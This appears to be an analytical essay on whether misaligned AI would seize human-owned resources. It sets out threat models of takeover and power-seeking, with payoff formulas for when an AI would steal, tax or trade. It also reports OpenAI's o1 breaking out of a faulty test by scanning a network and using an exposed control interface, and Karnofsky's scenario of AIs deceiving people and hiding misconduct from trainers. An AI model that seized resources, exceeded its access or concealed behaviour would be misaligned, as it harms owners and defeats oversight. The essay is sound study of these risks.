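# Would misaligned AI systems simply take what humans own?

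## What it would mean for an AI to expropriate

Expropriation means taking resources from their owners by force, fraud or intrusion, without payment or consent. Writers on AI risk use the word for a possible future in which AI systems take land, capital, goods and compute (the computing power AI runs on) from the people, firms and states that have a recognised claim to them.

Developers train an AI rather than writing out its goals line by line, and training can leave it with goals that differ from those its makers or users intended. Researchers call such an AI misaligned. Most of the fear of expropriation concerns a misaligned superintelligence, an AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly every task, which human owners might be unable to resist. The philosopher Bostrom (2012) writes in a note to *The Superintelligent Will* that humans might be threats to such an agent and "certainly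 constitute physical resources".

Many arguments about AI risk are based on the assumption that a seriously misaligned AI would normally seize everything humans own. Some economists and other writers disagree. They point out that buyers and sellers who care nothing for one another still trade, because theft usually leaves them worse off, and that an AI with alien goals might conclude the same.

### Goals and conduct

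Much of the confusion in the dispute comes from conflating misalignment, which is about what an AI wants, with expropriation, which is about what it does.

*Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (Thompson, 2025) uses an example to distinguish misalignment from expropriation. It takes a harsh reading of misalignment, in which the AI gives human welfare zero weight, and supposes that this AI wants to make as many paperclips as possible. The AI needs zinc, which humans own. It can pay the market price in cash, effort or compute, or it can steal the zinc. The goal of making paperclips doesn't determine which it does. An AI that gives no weight to human welfare or ownership for their own sake is badly misaligned, but it may still always buy its zinc if buying costs it less than stealing.

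An AI can also have faulty goals and take nothing from anyone. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) describes an AI that runs an electrical grid and ought to supply two towns, but whose objectives lead it to supply only one during certain storms. The second town may suffer badly, but the AI has not tried to acquire more computers or resisted the engineers who come to correct it. Carlsmith therefore distinguishes misaligned behaviour in general from misaligned power-seeking, which he regards as the main source of existential risk.

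An AI can also steal even if its goals are close to what its users intended. For example, an AI that keeps the books for a small firm might run out of compute and steal more by breaking into a stranger's server. (If a user tells an AI to steal, the problem is different, because a human is committing the theft and using the AI as a tool.) One theft does not make the bookkeeping AI an expropriating AI in the sense used here, which is an AI that takes all it can from owners and produces nothing for them.

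Five kinds of AI come up in the arguments.

| Kind | What it takes from owners | What it contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Expropriating AI | Everything it can reach | Nothing |
| Tribute-taking AI | A regular share, without their consent | It leaves them the means and a reason to keep producing, and may protect them from other takers |
| Trading AI with alien goals | Only what it pays for | Work and goods, at the agreed price |
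| Partially aligned AI | Mostly what it pays for or receives; more if the temptation is strong enough | Work, plus some regard for human interests or rules that nobody has to pay for |
| Aligned AI | What its makers or users intend it to use | Work towards their ends |

The tribute-taking AI corresponds to the "rational autocrat" in Thompson's model. It takes some of what humans make and leaves the rest so that there will be something to take next year.

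The table defines the first three kinds of AI by their conduct and the last two by their goals. A badly misaligned AI could fall under any of the first three. An AI can also change from one kind to another. One that trades honestly while theft looks hopeless may become an expropriator as soon as theft looks easy. An AI's behavior as a trader so far is some evidence about its goals, but weak evidence if it never had a good chance to steal.

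The definition of expropriation also excludes some bad outcomes. A reader's comment under a later essay by Carlsmith, *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (2024), describes an extreme case in which AIs lobby legally for permission to release waste heat, then cover the sea floor with factories and boil the oceans. Owners would lose everything, but it is not obvious that this would count as expropriation.

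### Why wanting resources does not settle how an AI gets them

The usual argument that misaligned AI systems would seize what humans own relies on a thesis called instrumental convergence. In Bostrom's formulation, sufficiently intelligent agents with any of a wide range of final goals will pursue similar intermediate goals, because these help them achieve their final goals. The philosopher Gallow summarizes this as the claim that a wide range of ends have common means. The standard list includes staying in existence, keeping one's goals unchanged, becoming more intelligent, developing technology and acquiring resources. For example, an AI that makes paperclips would want zinc and energy, and so would an AI that proves theorems, since computers need both.

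In a small demonstration cited in Carlsmith's 2021 report, the AI company OpenAI trained two teams of AIs to play hide and seek in a simulated space with movable blocks and ramps. The trainers rewarded the hiders for staying out of sight and the seekers for seeing them, but rewarded neither team for touching the objects. Both teams learned to grab the objects anyway because controlling them helped, and the hiders learned to lock up the ramps before the seekers could use them. Since nobody owned the objects or was offering them for sale, the experiment is evidence about whether agents will come to want resources, but hardly any evidence about how they would treat an owner.

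Instrumental convergence gives an AI a reason to want resources that others hold, but leaves open whether it would ask for them, bargain for them or take them. An early statement of the thesis, Self-Aware Systems' *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), lists "trade, manipulation, theft, domination, or murder" as ways a system might get such resources.

Whether an AI would take what humans own depends on its opportunities and on how difficult and risky the taking would be. Carlsmith illustrates this with people. Very few humans devote their lives to building a billion-dollar company, because the odds are too poor for the effort, but nearly all would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque, though their desire for money is much the same in both cases. He therefore treats instrumental convergence as an empirical claim about what advanced planning systems will tend to do,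 which could be false of particular systems.

In the best-known example of an AI with unlimited demand for resources, Bostrom imagines one that wants only to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it could go on acquiring resources without end to recheck the count and then to check its checking, provided that acquiring them has no relevant downside for the AI. Carlsmith's 2024 essay considers a similar AI, which wants to make a single paperclip, but adds a risk. If trying to take over the world carried even a 1% chance of getting the AI shut down and its paperclip destroyed, taking over the world to re-count one paperclip would look much less attractive.

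### The basic comparison

Suppose the world holds 100 units of resources. An AI can either earn 5 of them through lawful work or try to seize all 100. The attempt succeeds with probability p, and if it fails, the AI ends up with nothing.

If the AI values every unit equally, the attempt is worth 100p units on average, compared with a guaranteed 5 if it doesn't try, so it tries when p exceeds 5%. That threshold is low, because an AI just above it expects to lose about nineteen times out of twenty.

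The 5% comes from the numbers chosen, of course, and different numbers move it a long way. Write L for what the AI can hold lawfully, G for what it would hold after a successful seizure, and F for how far below "nothing" a failure would leave it, in the same units. The AI tries when

pG − (1 − p)F > L, which is the same as p > (L + F) / (G + F).

| Case | L | G | F | The AI tries when p exceeds |
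|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 5 | 100 | 0 | 5% |
| Larger lawful share | 20 | 100 | 0 | 20% |
| Conflict destroys half of everything | 5 | 50 | 0 | 10% |
| Failure brings a penalty worth 20 units | 5 | 100 | 20 | about 21% |
| All three changes at once | 20 | 50 | 20 | about 57% |

Law and custom control the lawful share, L, more directly than they control the other terms. If an AI is not allowed to own anything, its L is at or near zero, and almost any chance of successful expropriation is worth it for the AI to take.

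Winning is worth less to an AI if the fight destroys some of what it would take. Carlsmith compares this to a kingdom that someone would gladly accept as a gift but could only conquer by bombing it flat. In the starting case, if a war would destroy 96 of the 100 units, the AI does better to keep its lawful 5 than to fight for the remaining 4, even if it is certain to win.

Penalties apply only if an AI's attempt to expropriate fails. Thompson mentions fines, caps on electricity and compute, loss of internet access, and forfeiture of a bond the AI has posted for good behaviour. These deter only if somebody can still impose them afterwards.

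The odds an AI will accept also depend on how much it values each additional unit. An AI that cares less about its hundredth unit than its first will want better odds than 5%, while one for which 5 units are no better than none will accept far worse odds.

The formula leaves out how much the agent dislikes what it would have to do along the way, which Carlsmith calls inhibition in *When should we worry about AI power-seeking?* (2025). His example is an employee who could hack her company's payment system and thinks she has a 50-50 chance of success. If it works, she gets about $10 million and has to live abroad under another name. If it fails, the police may catch her. On money alone, the gamble beats almost any salary. Most employees would still turn it down, partly because they like their lives, fear prison, and do not want to lie and steal. A partially aligned AI might be in the same position.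 If it counts the theft itself as a loss of 40 units, whether or not the theft succeeds, the threshold in the starting case rises from 5% to 45%. A moderate dislike of stealing could therefore deter an AI that does not love humanity, as long as stealing is also risky.

When p is close to 1, the AI would almost never fail, so the penalty for failure barely matters. On Carlsmith's account, inhibitions matter less too, because an AI with many ways to take over can probably find one that its inhibitions don't rule out. If the AI prefers taking everything to keeping its lawful share, even very slightly, that is then enough to motivate a takeover. Carlsmith argues that the classic case for AI catastrophe relies heavily on this situation, in which one AI has such an advantage over everyone else that it can easily take over the world in many different ways. He finds it "disturbingly plausible", though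 not obvious, that a first superintelligence would be in that position if AI capabilities rose extremely fast. In the 2025 essay he also says that he left instrumental convergence too vague in some of his earlier work, and that the AI's whole set of options needs examining. That seems right, since much of the disagreement about what misaligned AIs would do is disagreement about p.

The same inequality shows how much an AI would need to be offered to settle peacefully. With no damage and no penalty, an AI that puts its chances at 20% loses nothing by accepting 20 units and leaving the other 80 alone. *Agenda: Infrastructure for Trading with Partially Misaligned AIs* proposes bargains of this form, and notes that an AI with a 99.9% chance of success would ask for 99.9% of the reachable universe. The proposal also considers an AI that misjudges its odds. Suppose it believes its chances are 20%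 when they are really 5%, and its lawful share is 10 units. It attacks, although it would do better to keep working. Because the p in the formula is the AI's own estimate, keeping defences secret can provoke attempts that disclosing them would have prevented. *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, which applies a standard bargaining model of war to humans and AIs, argues that information failures and an inability to make binding promises are both especially likely between them.

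All this assumes that the AI weighs possible gains and losses roughly by how likely they are, and that it cares about results far enough ahead to make use of what it seizes. An AI with ten minutes to finish a coding task, for example, would have little use for a stolen data centre.

### How many, and whether they would win

The arithmetic so far covers one AI making one decision. A world with advanced AI will probably contain a great many AIs, with different goals, lawful holdings and estimates of their chances of success. The dispute therefore involves two questions. The first is what share of AIs would try to expropriate, given their goals and the options open to them. The second is whether the other AIs would contain the expropriators if there were only a few.

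Someone can give an optimistic answer to one question and a pessimistic answer to the other. A person who expects 99 in 100 AIs to respect property can still be pessimistic if they think the remaining one would grow faster by stealing than the others would by working. Another person may expect most AIs to be misaligned, even badly, but stay fairly calm because they think owners, police and rival AIs would make stealing unlikely to be worth the risk for each of them.

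Counting expropriators is also difficult because AIs' behavior is correlated. A developer can run thousands of copies of one trained model, and if one copy would steal in a given situation, the others very likely would too. Carlsmith notes that some of this correlation plausibly extends across successive generations of models and across companies that train their models in similar ways. The correlation is weaker when training methods differ, so if an AI needs help from one that another company trained quite differently, there is a better chance that the second will refuse. A forecast that 1% of AIs will be expropriators could therefore mean that a few AIs misbehave every day, or that there is a 1% chance that nearly all of them misbehave at once.

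## The case that misaligned AIs would take everything

The view that a misaligned superintelligence would take everything humans own is closely associated with Bostrom, and with Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Carlsmith defends a more cautious version and puts probabilities on it.

None of them thinks the AI has to be hostile. Soares likes to repeat Yudkowsky's line that the AI neither hates you nor loves you, but you are made of atoms that it could use for something else. The argument does require the AI to have a goal that more matter and energy would help it achieve, and enough power to take them over everyone's objections.

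### From wanting resources to taking all of them

Instrumental convergence doesn't settle how much an AI would want, but pessimists argue that most large goals have no point at which more resources stop helping. For example, Soares argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* that more energy would let an AI think faster, design technology faster and launch faster space probes. Distant galaxies are steadily passing out of reach, so a faster start would let it reach more of them.

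An AI with mostly modest wants might also take everything. Yudkowsky suggests in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* that training could leave an AI with a hundred different wants. If a small farm could satisfy ninety-nine of them but the last is open-ended, the AI could always do a little better with more energy.

Yudkowsky argues that companies have a commercial reason not to settle for an AI that stops acquiring resources early. If OpenAI built an AI that escaped into the woods with one solar panel and bothered nobody, he says, OpenAI would consider it a failure and build another. He also argues that companies train for persistence whenever they train for hard problems. His example is o1, a 2024 OpenAI model, which OpenAI tested by asking it to break into a program and retrieve a secret piece of text. The program failed to start because of a fault in the test,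 so o1 scanned the network, found a control interface that somebody had left open, and started a new copy of the program with an instruction to print the secret. This is good evidence that training on hard problems produces persistence, but much weaker evidence that it produces AIs that would keep acquiring resources without limit, since o1 used its extra access to get the one thing it had been told to get.

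In *Why Would AI "Aim" To Defeat Humanity?*, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, argues explicitly that controlling the whole world is useful for almost any aim. He imagines an AI assistant told to buy a great television at a great price, which could do so by deceiving the seller or exploiting a security hole. He expects companies to notice such behaviour and train against it, but worries that they would correct only the cases they caught, and so reward AIs for hiding the rest. He is describing what would happen by default if companies raced ahead with trial-and-error training and took no specific measures against the problem, and he says he makes these assumptions partly to keep the analysis simple.

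Soares argues that an AI that wants a great deal would have reason to harvest the living things on Earth if they hold more energy than it takes to collect them. The rest of the solar system is much bigger, but an AI that can harvest the Sun can harvest life on Earth as well.

Yudkowsky makes the same point with money. The Earth catches about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's light, so an AI that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors (a Dyson sphere) would lose that share of the energy if it left a gap to keep the Earth lit. Yudkowsky puts the fortune of Bernard Arnault, the French businessman, at $170 billion, and the same share of that is about $77. Arnault could easily afford to send a stranger $77, but he doesn't do it just because he could. Likewise, an AI that could easily spare the Earth's sunlight would still need a reason to do so.

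The comparison is a response only to the claim that the size of the solar system would by itself protect humanity. Yudkowsky accepts that an AI that wanted to keep everyone alive could do so with little energy, since a human body runs on about 100 watts and eight billion people need only about 800 gigawatts.

The AI might gain little by not leaving humans alone. Soares recalls that burning a square metre of the biosphere yields about as much energy as ten days of sunlight on that square metre, though he says he hasn't checked the figure in years. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argues in a comment on Soares's essay that the total gain from killing humans is between a billionth and a trillionth of the AI's resources. He thinks most of that gain comes from speed, since keeping the Earth liveable while industry expanded might delay the AI by something more like a month than a year.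 With so little to gain, he argues, even a tiny preference for or against human survival would determine whether the AI spared humans. Soares replied that he was writing only about an AI with no such preference.

Christiano estimates what an AI would give up by keeping people alive, which is much less than it would give up by leaving them their property. An AI could keep the Earth warm and the farms running and still take every power station, mine and data centre. The case that misaligned AIs would take humans' property is therefore stronger than the case that they would cause human extinction, because an AI might care enough about humans to spare their lives but not enough to leave them most of what they own.

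Humans could also get in the way. Soares points out that people who have just built one superintelligence could build another, which might be a serious rival to the first. This gives an AI a reason to seize even things it has no use for, so that rivals can't use them. Carlsmith notes that in OpenAI's hide-and-seek experiment, one team took ramps that were useful mainly to the other team. An AI worried about rivals would have a similar reason to take chip factories and data centres.

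Soares thinks that killing everyone would be easier than watching them all. One of his commenters, however, argues that an advanced AI could assign several superintelligent guards to every human using less than a trillionth of its resources. That might well save people's lives but not much of their property, because the guards would have to keep people away from anything they could use to build a rival.

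The last step in the argument is that a strong enough AI could remove the owners with very little effort. Christiano mostly agrees, but concludes that a very powerful AI could protect itself from humans so easily that it would have no need to kill them. He worries more about weaker AIs, which might threaten or kill people because they couldn't be sure of winning otherwise, and about AIs fighting each other. A lead of a few days could let one AI take a much larger share of resources than its rivals, even though it would add almost nothing to what AIs could collect in total. Christiano considers this competition the most likely reason for humanity to die after an AI takeover, and puts the chance that a takeover kills billions nearer to 50% than 99%. Soares doubts that AIs would fight over resources for long, because he thinks one AI could quickly gain a decisive lead.

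### Carlsmith's probabilities

Carlsmith divides the argument into six claims about the years up to 2070. Each probability assumes that the claims above it are true.

| Claim | Probability |
|---|---|
| People can afford to build AIs that plan, understand how power works, and beat the best humans at tasks that bring power | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| It is much harder to build ones that would not seek power against their designers' intentions than ones that would, but look attractive to deploy | 40% |
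| Some of the deployed AIs seek power in ways that do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This grows until nearly all humans have permanently lost power | 40% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys most of what humanity's future could have been worth | 95% |

Multiplying these gives about 5%. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. He calls the numbers unstable, and when he tried low and high values for each claim, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%.

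The first two claims are about whether anyone builds such AIs. If both are true, the probabilities of the remaining claims multiply to about 10%. The fifth claim matters most here because it is the step from serious theft and damage to a loss of control over everything. Carlsmith gives it less than even odds, even if AIs have already done a trillion dollars of damage.

One reason for his caution is that training might produce AIs that never consider seizing power, just as most people never seriously consider murder. But such an AI would have to keep overlooking an option that it understood and that would serve its goals, which he calls "a delicate dance". He also expects a world with such AIs to have much better defences than the world of 2021, some of them run by other AIs. And he notes that an AI can be better than humans at many things without being able to do anything it likes.

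Carlsmith's version of the argument doesn't depend on a single AI taking over. No single human rules the world, but chimpanzees have very little say in what happens to it. He thinks humans would be in a precarious position if nearly all of the most capable AIs were seeking power against their designers' wishes and driving most economic growth. This would be true no matter how much the AIs competed with one another, in his view.

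He also considers a compromise in which humans share power with AIs they can't remove, but he doubts it would last. AIs with long-term goals would still have the same reasons to want more, and they would keep having chances to get it. Humans who lost power could still own property on paper, but if they couldn't enforce their claims, they would keep only what the AIs chose to leave them.

### Comparative advantage

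A common reply is that AIs would gain more by trading with humans than by robbing them, even if the AIs were better at everything, from making computer chips to digging ore. This argument relies on the principle of comparative advantage.

| | Chips in an hour | Tonnes of ore in an hour | Chips given up for each tonne of ore |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 100 | 50 | 2 |
| Human | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |

The AI is a hundred times better than the human at making chips and twenty-five times better at digging ore. But for each tonne it digs, the AI gives up 2 chips it could have made in that time, while the human gives up only half a chip. Both therefore gain if they trade at 1 chip a tonne. The human digs for an hour and gets 2 chips instead of making 1, and the AI gets 2 tonnes of ore for 2 chips instead of giving up 4 to dig it.

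Yudkowsky accepts this arithmetic and works through a similar example with two countries that make hot dogs and buns. But he objects that it assumes both sides will go on existing. Our human miner needs land and energy to live. Suppose the AI could use that land and energy to make 10 chips an hour. If it took them, it would gain 10 chips an hour and lose the 2 it was gaining from trade, leaving it 8 ahead, minus whatever resources the seizure used up.

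The human couldn't fix this by charging less. Even if the human gave the ore away, an hour of digging would save the AI only 4 chips, which is less than 10.

Noah Smith, an economics writer who thinks comparative advantage could keep humans in work, accepts part of this. *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies* reports that he grants full employment could break down if humans and AIs had to compete for something scarce, such as energy. *On comparative advantage and AGI* argues that comparative advantage ensures humans will have something useful to do, but doesn't ensure that it will pay enough to live on.

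Low wages and expropriation are different problems, though. If the miner's land is worth 10 chips an hour to the AI, the miner could stop digging and rent it out for 6. The AI would then make 4 chips an hour, twice what it gained by buying ore, and the miner would earn three times as much as before. So an owner could do well even if human work were worth almost nothing. But the AI would pay the rent only if taking the land would cost it more than 6 chips an hour. We can't use comparative advantage to work out whether it would, because the standard model assumes that nobody steals.

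Some of the more optimistic writing on this subject takes for granted that humans will own the AIs. *AGI will not make labor worthless* argues that humans won't be replaced as working horses were, partly because humans own the AIs and will spend the profits on things that other humans make. That may be right as long as humans do own the AIs, but it doesn't show that misaligned AIs would let humans keep their property.

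### Replacing the trading partner

Soares extends Yudkowsky's objection by arguing that an AI good enough at engineering could use a human's body and the resources that sustain it to build a more useful trading partner. In the mining example, the 10 chips might come from a robot that runs on the human's land and energy and digs 5 tonnes an hour instead of 2. Soares adds that the replacement might not require payment.

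Soares compares this with the way people treat farm animals. Humans keep cows because nobody can yet turn the same inputs into something people want more, and he expects the number of cows to fall sharply if laboratories learn to grow meat. The number of horses fell sharply when cars replaced them, and the many that survived did so mainly because some people enjoy having them around. Soares says humans could survive in the same way if the AI enjoyed having them around, but he doesn't think anyone knows how to build an AI that would.

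The argument is convincing for an AI that already has robots to replace human workers, but much less convincing for one that would still have to build them. An AI that depends on human miners, electricians and chip engineers would destroy its own suppliers if it took everything. The argument also requires energy to be scarce, because with plenty of energy the AI could run the robots and keep buying from humans.

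### Mice, dodos and ants

Yudkowsky and Soares ask readers to imagine a city where the law gives most of the property to ordinary mice (*Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, in the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*). The mice make the big decisions by running across a board with the options written on it, and the human residents are supposed to obey. Yudkowsky and Soares predict that the humans would soon have nearly all the real power. They don't claim to know how or when this would happen, but they think the arrangement is so unstable that anyone can predict it will end without knowing those details.

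They also point out that humans never respected the property rights of dodos, and that the legal protections animals have, such as those for pets and ecosystems, reflect what humans happen to value. They expect AIs to treat human ownership the same way, and argue that AIs could respect one another's property without respecting ours.

The mouse city illustrates well how little a legal title is worth when the owner can't enforce it. It is less useful as a prediction about humans and AIs, because humans, unlike mice, can notice fraud, hire lawyers, make promises and play rival groups off against each other. Yudkowsky and Soares would say that we'd do these things too slowly and too badly to matter to a superintelligence.

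Katja Grace, an AI researcher, made a similar criticism of the common claim that AIs won't trade with us because we don't trade with ants. She thinks ants could do a lot of useful work for people. They could clean the insides of pipes, drive other insects off crops, look for leaks inside walls, or stay out of our kitchens. She estimates that a million ants could live on about $3 of sugar a day and might clean the floor of a small cafeteria for about $5, which is less than a human cleaner would charge. We can't force ants to do most of this work, and she argues that we don't trade for it because we can't tell them what we want or what we would give in return, and they probably couldn't remember a deal long enough to keep it. An AI could talk to us, so this obstacle wouldn't exist.

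I find this persuasive as far as it goes.

Grace's argument defeats the simple version of the ant comparison, in which weakness alone rules out trade. Humans can't do everything ants can, but Grace accepts that AIs may eventually be able to do everything humans can, and the replacement argument would then apply again. *Comparative advantage and AI* contains the same disagreement about mosquitoes. One side says that trade usually fails because the parties can't coordinate, regardless of their relative power. The other replies that humans are close to being able to kill every mosquito, and might do it even if mosquitoes could bargain.

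### Whether war would cost more than trade

Matthew Barnett, who writes about the economics of AI, objects to Yudkowsky's comparison with Arnault. He points out that people get far more than $77 from billionaires by working for them. Some countries have little or no army, and their stronger neighbours still trade with them instead of invading. Barnett thinks this is because war usually leaves both sides worse off than a compromise would, even when one side is much stronger. He expects AIs to start out within an existing system of laws and contracts, and thinks they could get rich without overthrowing it. He doesn't claim that humans will keep control of everything forever.

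His examples show that large differences in power and wealth don't generally lead to robbery, but they are less reassuring about a superintelligence, which may not face the same constraints. A billionaire can't use the food and housing that support a worker to make a better worker, and a country that invades a small neighbour risks ruining the economy it wanted and alarming other powerful countries.

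The AI's expected losses from a war also limit how much the owners could keep through a compromise. Suppose an AI is certain to win a war for 100 units of resources but would lose 10 units fighting it. It will accept any deal that leaves it with more than 90, so the owners could keep at most 10. If the AI would lose only a billionth of a unit, they could keep at most a billionth of a unit. So even if Barnett is right that the AI would prefer a deal to a war, the owners could still lose almost everything.

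### What has to be true

An AI would take everything only if it were overwhelmingly strong, could seize things with little loss to itself, gained more by taking what humans have than by trading for it, and did not care about humans at all. An overwhelmingly strong AI could usually seize things with little loss, but not always, since even a war it was sure to win could be ruinous. If an AI would gain as little as Christiano thinks from taking the last of what humans need, it would do so only if it had almost no concern for them. But it could have little regard for human ownership and still let people live.

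These conditions could arrive years apart. An AI might be able to outwit its makers long before robots could run mines, power stations and chip factories without human help. Until then it would usually do better to trade, though Carlsmith warns that this could change sooner if other misaligned AIs had already thrown society into disorder.

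## The case that taking everything would not pay

An AI that is overwhelmingly strong and cares nothing for humans might still lose by taking everything they own, because people with nothing left produce very little worth taking. Henry Thompson, an economist at the University of Mississippi, develops this argument through four small games, which he first posted in November 2025 and revised in June 2026. All four use his example of a paperclip-making AI that needs zinc owned by humans, but they differ in how humans can respond.

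The AI's possible gains go by the same letters throughout.

| Symbol | What the AI gains |
|---|---|
| S | By taking everything at once |
| T | By taking a share each year and leaving the rest |
| s | By taking what it can from people who have already lost everything, moved production away or cut back |
| E | By buying zinc at the market price |
| I | By leaving humans alone and doing something else |
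| −P | By stealing and then suffering a punishment |

S is always the largest, since stealing gets the AI the zinc without paying for it.

### When humans can punish theft

The AI moves first and either buys the zinc or steals it. If it steals, the humans, acting through a government, can let the theft go or spend resources to recover the zinc and punish the AI. The AI's payoff is S if it steals and goes unpunished, E if it buys, and −P if it steals and is punished, with S > E > −P. Humans do best when the AI buys. Theft and punishment both leave them worse off, and the result depends on which harms them more.

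Suppose humans would lose 10 units from a theft and 4 from punishing it. They would punish it, and the AI can predict this, so it buys what it wants instead of stealing. But if they would lose 15 units from punishing the theft, the AI can predict that they would let it go, so it steals.

When humans' threat is credible, they sell their zinc at full price, even to an AI that has no regard for them. Thompson adds that humans might sensibly tolerate some theft, as societies tolerate some crime because stopping all of it would cost too much.

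An AI may be able to influence how much humans lose by punishing it, though. Switching off an AI that runs a country's hospitals and power grid would disrupt both, so that AI might get away with taking a lot. An AI could also steal in small amounts, each too small to be worth punishing. This game has only one round, so humans gain nothing by building a reputation for toughness, whereas governments often punish petty thieves at a loss to deter the next ones.

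### When humans can leave

Now suppose the AI is too strong to punish but has rivals. Several equally strong AIs each control an area and can't rob people in another AI's area. The game repeats indefinitely, say once a year. Each year the local AI can buy, steal everything, or skim, which means taking little enough that people stay. The humans can then do nothing, try to punish it, or move part of their zinc production to a rival's area. Trying to punish it would leave them worse off and achieve nothing, so they never do.

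The AI's payoffs are now S > T > s > E. Humans rank payment first, then skimming, then life under the rival, and losing everything year after year last. Their strategy is to leave for good if the local AI ever steals everything. The AI has reason to believe they would leave, because anyone who stayed would expect to lose everything again.

Stealing everything therefore brings the AI one big haul followed by small ones, so an AI that is patient enough steals only part each time. It never buys the zinc, because stealing part of it brings in more than buying does, but it leaves people enough to make staying worthwhile. Thompson calls this a "market for theft", in which AIs compete by taking less.

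The market works only if some rival takes less than everything. Thompson suggests that a rival might, for example, want less zinc or be more benevolent. If the AIs colluded, people would have no better alternative.

The ability to leave also protects some owners much more than others. People, money and software can move, but mines, farms and forests can't. A local AI that wanted land more than labour might prefer that the people leave.

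### When humans have nowhere to go

In the next game a single AI rules everyone, and humans have no moves. Each year the AI chooses whether to buy from humans, tax them or steal everything they own. Taxation is also theft, because humans get nothing in return, but it leaves them a reason to keep producing. The AI's payoffs are still ordered S > T > s > E. This time s is low because people who have lost everything have little reason to make more zinc, or no longer have the tools to do so. Humans prefer payment to taxation, and taxation to losing everything.

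The idea comes from the economist Olson's *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (1993), which compares bandits who rob a place and move on with a bandit who settles down and rules it. In 1920s China, the warlord Feng Yu-hsiang taxed his subjects heavily, but most of them apparently preferred him to the roving bandits his army fought. A bandit who means to collect every year loses out if people stop farming, so he takes only part of the harvest and keeps other thieves away. Olson calls this stake in the subjects' output an encompassing interest. He compares such a ruler to a rancher who protects and waters his cattle.

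Whether an AI would behave like the rancher depends on its discount factor, δ, a number between 0 and 1 for how much it values next year compared with this year. If it taxes every year, it gets T + δT + δ²T and so on, which adds up to T/(1 − δ). If it takes everything in the first year, it gets S at once and s in every later year, which adds up to S + δs/(1 − δ). Taxing is at least as good when

T/(1 − δ) ≥ S + δs/(1 − δ).

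Multiplying both sides by (1 − δ) and rearranging gives

δ ≥ (S − T)/(S − s).

The numerator is what the AI gives up this year by taxing instead of stealing, and the denominator is how much its yearly takings fall after it has stolen everything. The same condition determines whether the AI with rivals takes only part of what humans own or all of it.

Suppose S = 100, T = 40 and s = 10. The threshold discount factor is then 60/90, or about 0.67. An AI with a discount factor of 0.9 values taxing at 400 units and stealing at 190, so it taxes. An AI with a discount factor of 0.5 values taxing at 80 and stealing at 110, so it steals.

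A threshold of 0.67 isn't very demanding. Someone with that discount factor would rather have $67 today than $99 next year, and most people who save for a pension are far more patient.

Even a patient AI could tax humans heavily. Olson's ruler keeps raising taxes until a further rise would bring in less money. Suppose people make 100 units when untaxed, and one unit less for every percentage point of tax. The AI collects the most at a 50% rate, when people make 50 units, hand over 25 and keep 25. That is much better for them than losing everything, but it is a quarter of what they would have had without the AI.

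Humans might get something back in public services. If a ruler collects a third of any increase in his subjects' income, he gains by spending a dollar on roads or public order as long as this raises their income by more than three dollars. Thompson thinks an AI that enslaved humans might give them food, healthcare and education for similar reasons. The argument rules out cruelty only when it lowers output.

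He also suggests that the AI might limit itself, for instance by fixing its tax schedule in advance, so that people would feel safe producing more. Olson doubts such promises because nobody can enforce them against a ruler who can overrule every judge. Subjects therefore never fully believe them, and invest less than they would if they trusted the ruler.

### If the AI can do without the people

This argument depends on the AI getting less each year after seizing everything than it would from taxing. Suppose that it can run the mines better than humans did, and gets 50 units a year from them after the seizure instead of 10. Stealing then brings in 100 units this year and 50 in every later year, while taxing brings in 40 every year. The threshold for the discount factor becomes (100 − 40)/(100 − 50) = 1.2, and since a discount factor can't be higher than 1, even a very patient AI would steal.

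The assumption in Thompson's model that T is larger than s excludes this case. If S is 100 and T is 40, the AI needs to be increasingly patient as s rises towards T.

| Yearly take after a total seizure (s) | Discount factor needed for taxing |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.67 |
| 30 | 0.86 |
| 39 | 0.98 |
| 50 | 1.2, which is impossible |

The threshold also depends on how much the first seizure yields. If humans had enough wealth to make S 400, with T still at 40 and s at 10, the threshold would be 0.92.

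In the model, the AI must also either tax everything or seize everything, but in practice it could seize the mines and tax the miners. Miners who expect to lose their wages will work less, but the amount of ore in the ground doesn't depend on what its owner expects. An encompassing interest therefore protects people's work much better than their land. Factories are somewhere in between, because the AI can take existing ones but has some reason not to frighten investors if it relies on humans to build more.

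Thompson defends his assumption that human output would stay valuable by appealing to comparative advantage. The AI might have more valuable uses for its computing power than making zinc, such as interstellar engineering or designing nanomachines. It would then do better by leaving zinc production to humans and taxing them.

The economist Restrepo's paper *We Won't be Missed* (2025) provides some support for this case. In his model, computers can do every economically valuable kind of work, and they eventually take over all the work that growth depends on. But humans may keep some of the less essential work, because computing power is more useful elsewhere. Restrepo suggests defending against asteroids and mastering fusion energy as examples of these better uses (quoted in Fortune, 2026). In the podcast episode *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, Seth Benzell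 and Andrey Fradkin discuss the model as a possible formal version of the argument that an AI would keep humans around because its own time is valuable.

The same model also limits how much human work could be worth to the AI. Wages settle at the value of the computing power needed to reproduce the work, and labour's share of total income falls towards zero. Humans still make something the AI can tax, but it would never give up more for their work than the cost of having machines do it. Yudkowsky similarly points out that selling Arnault a cookie for $77 works only if Arnault can't get one for less elsewhere.

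That limit could fall quickly. According to *From AGI to ASI* (2026), if the cost of computing fell fourfold every year, a job that needs $1 billion of computing today would cost just under $1,000 in ten years. The paper cautions that more advanced AIs might need much more computing power, which would partly cancel the savings. In Restrepo's model, cheap computing wouldn't automatically make human work worthless, because the value of that work depends on what else the AI could do with the computing power. But if machines needed less and less computing power to produce a tonne of zinc, the maximum value of human zinc miners' work would fall too.

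Physical work might keep its value longer. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) builds on the observation that seeing, moving and handling objects, which humans find easy, often take enormous amounts of computing, while mathematics takes relatively little. If essential physical work needs enough computing power, humans could keep doing it for a long time and retain a share of total income. Zinc mining is therefore a fairly favourable example for Thompson.

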